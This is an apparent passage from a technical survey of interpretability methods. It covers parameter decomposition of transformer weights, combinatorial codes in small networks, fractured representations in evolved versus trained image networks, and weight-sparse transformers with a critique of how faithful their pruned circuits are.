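A second transformer, the causal importance function, reads the activations of all the model's layers and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. An importance of 1 means that the piece has to stay. An importance of 0 means that we should be able to remove any amount of it. During training, each piece gets a mask m, a multiplier somewhere between its importance and 1, and the masked pieces replace the original matrix:

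W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

For example, a piece with an importance of 0.3 can have any mask from 0.3 to 1. The matrix Δ is what remains of the original weights after subtracting all the pieces. Its importance is 0 by definition, so the pieces have to work with or without it.

The training loss has five terms:

loss = β₁ × (mismatch with adversarial masks) + β₂ × (mismatch with random masks) + β₃ × (importance) + β₄ × (frequency) + β₅ × (size of Δ)

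The mismatch is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model. Random masks are drawn uniformly from the permitted range. For adversarial masks, an optimiser adjusts the values within the same range to maximise the mismatch. The random-mask and adversarial-mask terms push importances up, since a piece with an importance of 1 cannot be removed. The third term pushes them down by penalising every piece that counts as important at a position.

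The frequency term discourages two unrelated pieces from merging into one. If they share a write direction u, then uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is still rank one, so they can merge into a single piece. Suppose each is necessary at 8 positions, with no overlap. The importance term counts 16 uses whether or not they merge. The frequency term gives a piece with n uses a penalty of roughly n × log₂(1 + n). The total is 2 × 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 51 for two separate pieces and 16 × log₂ 17 ≈ 65 for the merged piece, so the term favors keeping them separate. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the frequency term as a stand-in for simplicity, and say they have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

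### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The method split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer transformer into 38,912 pieces. The transformer has 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. The split left out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. Training left about 10,000 pieces in use. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were necessary at any one position.

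How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on how many stay on:

| What runs in place of the original matrices | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original matrices | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All pieces, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it had the same loss. A model made only of the important pieces predicts text about as well as the original did a tenth of the way through its training, even though the differences in loss look small. By the same measure, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when researchers put it into a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is rough because the models are so different.

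The masked model did worse in adversarial tests, which search for the most damaging masks. After 20 search steps, its divergence from the original model was 0.83, and the text it generated still made some sense. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, so a long enough search makes the predictions much worse than blind guessing, even though the masks remove only pieces that the importance function had marked as unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for full robustness, but they suspect that much more robustness is achievable.

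The requirement does seem to prevent feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with three nearly parallel copies, each for its own kind of text, and marked only one as important at a time. The output would be right with the other two removed, but the masks can also turn them back on, which would make the output about three times too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly stricter count than the one above). Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, regardless of how many they had.

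### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the necessary pieces. For the same number of active parts, the pieces raised the model's loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. This was true for three ways of counting parts, including one that counted all the parameters involved.

The comparison gave the pieces an advantage, though, because they were trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained only to reproduce the output of each MLP. When the researchers matched the training objectives, the pieces no longer outperformed the transcoders. The pieces still did reasonably well on objectives they weren't trained on, whereas each transcoder tended to overfit its training objective.

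A clearer advantage is that the same method splits attention layers, which attribution graphs usually freeze. A head's attention score between two tokens comes from a query matrix applied to one token and a key matrix applied to the other. If both matrices are sums of pieces, the score is a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, and we can examine each pair separately. The second layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so there are only 720 pairs.

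One of these pairs makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both of its pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any of the others had little effect on the average attention pattern. Researchers usually attribute this behaviour to a single "previous token head", but here the weights of both pieces are spread over several attention heads, so it would be a mistake to study that head alone.

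### The princess and the emoticon

For the text "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To find the pieces behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for new importances that preserved only the probability of "her" at that position. They did this once with adversarial masks and once without:

| Search | Pieces kept | Others removed | Others randomly masked | Others adversarially masked |
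|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The last three columns give the probability of "her". The six pieces form two short paths. On the first path, pieces in the first MLP respond to "princess", and pieces in the last attention layer carry the information that she is female to the next position. Removing the last piece on this path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". On the second path, two pieces in the third MLP respond to the verb "lost" and raise the scores of pronouns.

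The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", but they give it a higher probability than the full model does because they leave out the pieces that support other predictions. The adversarial masks reveal this by selectively restoring those pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that tests a circuit by removing everything else at once. The graph of 150 pieces is closer to what the model does, but the drop to 0.443 means that it is still missing something, and they didn't try to explain the whole graph.

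They repeated the search with "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 pieces in the larger graph, 95 appeared again at the same position, but the pieces that carry the information about being female did not. When they ran the six pieces from the prince's smaller graph on the princess sentence, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun by default.

Because each piece has its own write direction, researchers can edit a single piece by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third MLP that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

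The hand edit worked but had some side effects on other text. For comparison, they used LoRA, a standard technique, to train a small addition to the same matrix to do the same job. With 947 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit. With ten, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. They describe the task as cherry-picked because the model has several pieces that deal only with emoticons. The edit was the first one they tried.

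### What the pieces explain

One reason to work with the weights is that a substitute can produce the right outputs through a different computation. A transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and uses different nonlinear units, so it can compute things in ways the original layer couldn't. The cross-layer transcoder that collapsed a two-step XOR calculation into one step is an example. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that to avoid this, we would have to know the form of the network's computation before choosing the substitute. Any combination of parameter components, however, is a possible setting of the network's own weights. Changing the model also requires changing its weights, and a transcoder feature doesn't show which ones.

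This argument supports the choice of parts, but it doesn't show that the parts explain the computation. The lines in the princess graph come from gradients on one sentence and measure how strongly one part influenced another. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone, because that would also require knowing how the parts combine inside each nonlinearity, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

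Interference remains here too. The virtual weight from one piece to a later one depends on how well the first's write direction lines up with the second's read direction, so in a crowded residual stream nearly every piece has some connection to nearly every later one. Bushnaq and colleagues report that pieces interact more often than they matter for the output. They leave the unimportant pieces out of their graphs, which works for one sentence at a time, but a diagram of the whole model would be as cluttered as one made of transcoder features.

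The method also assumes that the mechanisms sum to the weights, which isn't true of the single weight of 2 that doubled two opposite features. A rank-one piece can likewise serve two features, one when its dot product with the input is positive and the other when it is negative. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single piece seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the dot product.

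Finally, a piece of the weights doesn't have to correspond to a feature. One of the six pieces in the princess graph is active on female names and text about women, but also in various scientific contexts. So even in the simplified circuit, the information about being female passes through a polysemantic piece.

### Decomposing the model for chosen inputs only

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of compute, and much of the result is irrelevant to someone who wants to understand one behaviour. Running the decomposition only on the relevant inputs, as Christensen and Smith did with their two sentences, would be simpler, but those inputs produce activations along only some of the directions in a layer's activation space. The training loss doesn't constrain how the pieces act on the other directions, so removing pieces can have unpredictable effects on other text.

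Vigouroux and Sharkey solve this by training on two sets of text. On the target text, the pieces must reproduce the model's output while an adversary removes any amount of the remainder Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to the pieces on both sets but never to Δ, so anything the model uses only on ordinary text ends up in Δ. The remaining pieces process the target text, and training shapes them to interfere as little as possible with everything else.

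They applied this to the same four-layer model, with CSS (the code that sets the layout of web pages) as the target. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces instead of nearly 10,000. A model made only of these pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, compared with at least 2 on every other language they tried.

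So the pieces are enough for CSS, but the model also uses many of them for other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't delete all 1,638 to make the model forget CSS without also making it worse at other text, but they could delete individual pieces specific to CSS. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it makes the model worse at CSS while barely affecting its performance on other languages.

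The researchers' clearest result comes from a larger, 12-layer model and two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition gave 248 pieces, some of which mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. Removing the pieces specific to one library stopped the model from predicting that library's abbreviation and hardly affected its predictions on other text. When the researchers instead decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, removing any piece had heavy side effects.

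They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of these pieces. The model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in ordinary code, and most of its other predictions stayed nearly the same. This is good evidence that the pieces do what they seem to do, because they were not trained to keep working after a swap. But they tried this on only two pairs, and short memorised phrases are probably among the easiest things to isolate.

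This is the closest parameter decomposition has come to isolating one computation, but the result depends on the chosen text. In the four-layer model, the two import prompts gave 77 pieces, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same prompts. The count is lower partly because pieces that always act together in fixed proportions on the target text can merge into one. More varied text would separate them. The researcher also chooses inputs rather than a feature, so the result includes everything the model needs to predict the next token on those inputs.

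The method can also miss backup mechanisms. In the example f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), either part is enough, so the importance penalty is lower when the method keeps a and ignores b. To test for this, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy transformer to copy a number in both of its attention layers, so either layer would be enough. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS pieces but not in those for numpy and pandas.

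### Tying each piece to a feature

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, address the gap between pieces and features directly. They train a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together, with one piece for each feature. When feature c is active, piece c is on, and otherwise it's off. The pieces that are on have to reproduce the output of their own matrix:

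Wx ≈ Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 if it isn't. The method compares outputs at the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. This makes large models easier to handle.

They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, with a language model as judge. The judge saw four texts on which a given piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time for their method and 20% for adversarial decomposition. In Qwen-3-8B, the figures were 57% and 22%.

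These results seem to conflict with those of Bushnaq and colleagues, who found their pieces about as coherent as transcoder features on a similar test. The two studies used different models, and Cao and colleagues decomposed a single matrix instead of the whole model. Their scores suggest that adversarial decomposition doesn't yet work well on larger models, at least when other researchers run it this way.

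The gain in readability comes with a weaker argument that the pieces belong to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues based that argument on requiring that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that we can remove inactive ones in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements because adding them gave mixed or worse results. Without them, the method differs little from a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues treat as a special case where a feature's encoder vector is also the piece's read direction. In Qwen-3-8B, this special case scored 60%, about the same as the full method.

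The pieces can still help find mechanisms in the weights. Cao and colleagues split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, looked for the circuit behind the name task, and found pieces that match the known roles of several attention heads. One of those heads attends to the repeated name so that later heads avoid it. Deleting one pair of query and key pieces from the weights largely suppressed this head's attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were coarser than expected. One responds to any token that follows a name, although the task depends on which name it was.

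### Reading codes from the signs of the weights

All these methods train something new to find the pieces. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, instead read a small network's computation directly from the pattern of positive and negative weights. Their idea is that a network computes a feature on a group of neurons, which they call its code. To compute x₃ AND x₆, for example, it gives both inputs positive weights to the same group, and every neuron in the group computes roughly

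ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

This is 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise 0. Other features use other groups. The groups overlap, so single neurons are polysemantic. As long as the overlaps are small, each group as a whole still gives the right answer.

In networks with one hidden layer, trained on logical formulas, these codes were visible in the weights. One network used an unexpected method to check that each of eight pairs of inputs had at least one input on. It detected pairs with both inputs off and output "no" if there were any, rather than checking each pair for an input that was on.

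Another test used a very simple vision task, in which a network with 128 hidden neurons had to report whether a row of 128 pixels contained four consecutive ones. Most of the neurons that push the answer towards yes had runs of exactly four positive weights. Each possible position of the four ones had a code of about 13 neurons, and any two codes shared between two and three neurons on average.

Adler and colleagues used these codes and the neurons' activations to locate the runs of ones exactly in 83% of images, although the network had been trained only to answer yes or no. On the yes-or-no question, the codes gave about 7% false alarms and missed about 8% of the runs, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the network itself. So the codes capture most of the computation but not all. Adler and colleagues found each code by searching for neurons with four positive weights at the right position,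 which they could do only because they already knew what feature they were looking for.

For deeper networks, they propose thinking of each weight matrix as a product of two:

W = C × D

D decodes the previous layer's codes into one number per feature, and C spreads these numbers over the codes that the next features need. If we knew the first layer's codes, we could work out how the second layer decodes them, then find the second layer's codes, and so on up the network. This would recover a feature's computation from the weights alone. The work so far has taken only preliminary steps, in networks with a single hidden layer that follows an embedding or feeds several outputs. Its description of a whole deep network as a chain of products of C and D leaves out the nonlinearities. Any mistake in an early layer's codes would also carry over into the decoding of every later layer.

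## Training networks whose computations are easier to separate

Pruning, transcoders and parameter decomposition all start from a trained network. Another option is to change the training so that there is less to separate afterwards. How well this can work depends on why features become entangled.

One possible reason is lack of room. The pentagon network has to mix five features because it has only two dimensions, and Adler and Shavit's limit on how many features a layer can compute suggests that larger networks can run out of room too. Another possibility is that a tidier solution would fit but training doesn't find it. Nearly all networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. If a tidy computation and a messy one give the same output, they have the same error, so reducing the error doesn't by itself favor the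 tidy one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that lack of room can't explain. Each of the small networks it studies draws a single picture by computing every pixel's colour from the pixel's position and its distance from the centre. Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel gives another picture, which shows what the neuron does on every input the network ever gets.

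Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more favourites from 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm made the next 15 by randomly changing the favourites' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors didn't have to aim for any particular picture, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random starting weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull image. The resulting image looks the same as the original. The architecture could represent the evolved solution, so limited capacity does not explain why gradient descent didn't find it.

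In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's internal patterns are irregular, and symmetry appears only at the output.

A small example shows how two networks can agree on every pixel and still differ in this way. Suppose the brightness of a pixel should equal its horizontal distance from the centre. One network computes w × |x| with w = 1, and the other computes w1 × ReLU(x) + w2 × ReLU(−x) with both weights equal to 1. Now double one weight in each:

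| Position x | Both networks before | w doubled | w1 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first network's picture gets brighter but stays symmetric. The second network's picture becomes lopsided, because it handles the two sides separately.

Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it computes one idea in several separate pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent affect each other. For example, a representation would be fractured if it had one wheel detector for cars and another for buses, instead of sharing one for both.

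Kumar and colleagues tested the skull networks by changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In another evolved network, which draws an apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually breaks the symmetry or distorts several parts of the picture at once. The published examples are the best ones from each kind of network, but Kumar and colleagues also released all the others.

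A feature can be any direction in activation space, so examining single neurons might miss it. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained network's activations along the directions in which they vary most, but the result was only slightly more orderly. The difference between the two networks also remained when the researchers changed groups of weights in random directions. Networks with only ReLU activations were fractured too.

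These results come from three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and Kumar and colleagues judged the networks mostly by eye. The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Each picture is the output of a small network built from functions such as sines and bell curves, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, whereas a photograph might not have one. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a follow-up, again takes its orderly networks from Picbreeder.

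Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce given Picbreeder images without human visitors to guide it. Its networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the search method, so gradient descent may not be the cause either. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, so later generations could build on it.

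For language models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 gets both right, but that doesn't tell us whether it has a single procedure for adding, just as getting every pixel of the copied skull right doesn't tell us how the network computes the image.

### Which connections are available

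Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether gradient descent can reach the orderly solutions when given the evolved network's pattern of connections. After they trained new weights on that pattern, many of the neurons became symmetric, but the network was still less orderly than the original.

They also started from fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose activations nearly duplicated those of another neuron in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns.

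The improvement was measured by changing each weight slightly and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three pictures, while the new method scored above 0 on each. The score peaked at a different network depth for each picture and fell quickly in deeper or shallower networks.

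The score is rough, since a weight that does almost nothing also passes the test. Still, the comparison suggests that gradient descent doesn't inevitably tangle a network's computations. The tangling depends on which connections the network has, and having fewer of them isn't enough to prevent it.

### Keeping most weights at zero

The AlexNet trained with a penalty on whole kernels was a mild attempt to make a network's connections sparse. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers at OpenAI, and in the sparsest of these only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

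Gao and colleagues call the coordinates of the residual stream "channels". A neuron needs 100 nonzero weights to read a feature whose direction mixes 100 channels, but only one if the feature has its own channel. A model limited to a small number of nonzero weights can therefore do more if it gives features their own channels. Rotating the residual stream is harmless in an ordinary model, but in a sparse model it would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the individual channels are no longer arbitrary.

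Gao and colleagues start training with all the weights available. After every step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, reducing the number they keep over the first half of training. A weight at zero still gets updates, so it can return if it becomes large enough. They also limit activations, keeping about one in four wherever they apply this limit.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

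The method prunes individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to residual channels. Each of these parts has a switch, and the method adjusts the switches to reduce the sum of the task loss and the number of parts left on. A part that is off takes its average value over the training data. The same switch settings apply to every prompt and token, so the result is one circuit for the whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

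Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one, in which nearly all weights are nonzero. The two models predicted code equally well overall, but the sparse model's circuits reached the same loss on the tasks with about one-sixteenth as many connections. Removing only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

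When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. This is some evidence that features had been competing for too few channels. But a wider model also offers more ways to place the same number of connections, so the improvement may not come only from reduced superposition.

### Nine connections that close a string

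The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. The opening mark and the bracket before it form a single token, and the model has to produce the matching mark later.

In the first step, two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token and write to two channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

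In the second step, an attention head uses the first channel to decide where to attend and the second to decide what to copy. To see how this works, let the first channel be 4 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The model turns these numbers into attention by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the share that goes to the opening mark is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10) ≈ 0.85

If the second channel is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.85 in one case and −0.85 in the other. A positive output makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative one makes it use a single mark. (These numbers are invented, but the steps are the model's.)

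This comes close to isolating the computation of one feature, the type of quotation mark, from input to output. The two neurons and the attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone might have found this circuit by following connections, without knowing the task.

Another circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the method would work like this:

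| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets (right) |
| Nested list with a long row | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both kinds of trick on the model, and both worked. The full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists. These failures are stronger evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit and had not used them to find it.

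Circuits for more complex tasks were harder to separate. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the diagram leaves out other parts with another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. In the harder circuits, concepts are often still spread over several parts that also have other functions.

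### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this difference comes from the hardware. Graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A matrix with scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the fast units.

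For a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes its predictions worse. Longer training improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to become as capable as the best dense ones.

They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", one before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, some forward passes start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and their predictions have to match the dense model's.

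To test the link, Gao and colleagues picked a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They changed its value from double to single, translated the change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

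They call these results preliminary. The tests show that the bridge can find where the dense model stores a piece of information, but not that the dense model computes it the same way as the sparse one. This approach therefore has the same weakness as a transcoder.

### Small circuits can still be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, the three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but four tests suggested that they didn't reflect what the models were doing.

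Drori pruned a model to find a circuit for a nonsense task. After "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when", and after the same words with a male name it had to predict "is". About 30 parts were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10. Pruning can therefore build a circuit for something the model never learned to do.

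In the circuit for the sensible version, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, although the same head attends strongly to the name in the full model. The circuit still worked because it retained only parts that respond to names, so the other tokens added almost nothing.

Some parts also changed roles. One detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

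The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model got 81% of such sentences right, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used the second rule and were almost always wrong on the same-gender sentences.

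Part of the trouble may come from the final normalisation. Suppose the full model's vector has length 10 and contributes 1 to the right answer. After dividing by the length, the contribution is 0.1. A pruned model might contribute only 0.5, but if its vector has length 1, the contribution stays at 0.5, so the circuit gives the right answer a higher score than the full model does. When Drori held the normalisation scale at the full model's value, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

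This may not all apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, for two reasons. First, Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, but used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. With averages, Drori's circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" had around 100 parts. However, a commenter on Drori's post reports that averages generally gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Second, Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit correctly predicted failures of the full model, which most of Drori's circuits for the two-name task might not have done.

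Gao and colleagues accept that their test is imperfect. They found it much harder to pass a stricter test that replaces each removed part with values it takes on other inputs. In another reply to Drori, someone who works on parameter decomposition recommends testing circuits with adversarial masks, as that method does. Nobody in this exchange had yet checked whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruned circuits have to pass such a test.

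Drori blames the pruning and doesn't claim that sparse training fails. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports that distinction with evidence from single weights instead of circuits. It tested Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and another dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which wasn't true of the dense models. Sparse connections can also be built into the substitute instead of the model. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, two features are either connected or not, so nobody has to choose a cutoff for weak connections.

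### Deciding in advance where a computation goes

In sparse training, the network learns which connections to use. Other designs restrict where a computation can happen, most simply by splitting some layers into branches with no connections between them. A layer that links 100 neurons to 100 others has 10,000 weights. Splitting it into two branches of 50 neurons each leaves 2 × 2,500 = 5,000 weights, and the weights in one branch can't affect the other until the branches join. The 50 neurons in each branch can still mix their features, so branches can separate groups of features more easily than single features.

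A penalty on connection length is less rigid. Each neuron gets a position in space, and the penalty for a connection is the size of its weight times the distance it covers. For a weight of 2, the penalty is 6 over a distance of 3, but only 2 over a distance of 1. This favours placing neurons that work together close to each other, which could make groups of them easy to see on a map. It also favours fewer connections, but a neuron can have short connections and still respond to unrelated things.

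Gradient routing uses labels on the training data to control which neurons each example updates. For instance, text about biology might update only one chosen block of neurons, while all other text updates the rest. The aim is to remove what the model learned about biology by deleting that block later. This separates a broad topic chosen in advance, but features inside the block, such as those for cells and for proteins, can still be entangled. The block may also depend on features computed elsewhere, since the whole model runs on every input.

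Many large language models already use a form of separation called a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several blocks of neurons, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this might keep unrelated computations apart, or that it might cause another kind of fracture, in which several experts each have to learn the same principle. The experts might also be so large that the division makes little difference. Kumar and colleagues expect people to keep arguing about both experts and sparsity until someone measures their effects.

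Gao and colleagues point out that an ordinary expert in a mixture-of-experts model still has dense weights, so the router alone doesn't separate the features within it. They would like to build experts with sparse weights instead. Because each token would use only some of the experts, the model could have more nonzero weights in total without having to compute its features in superposition.
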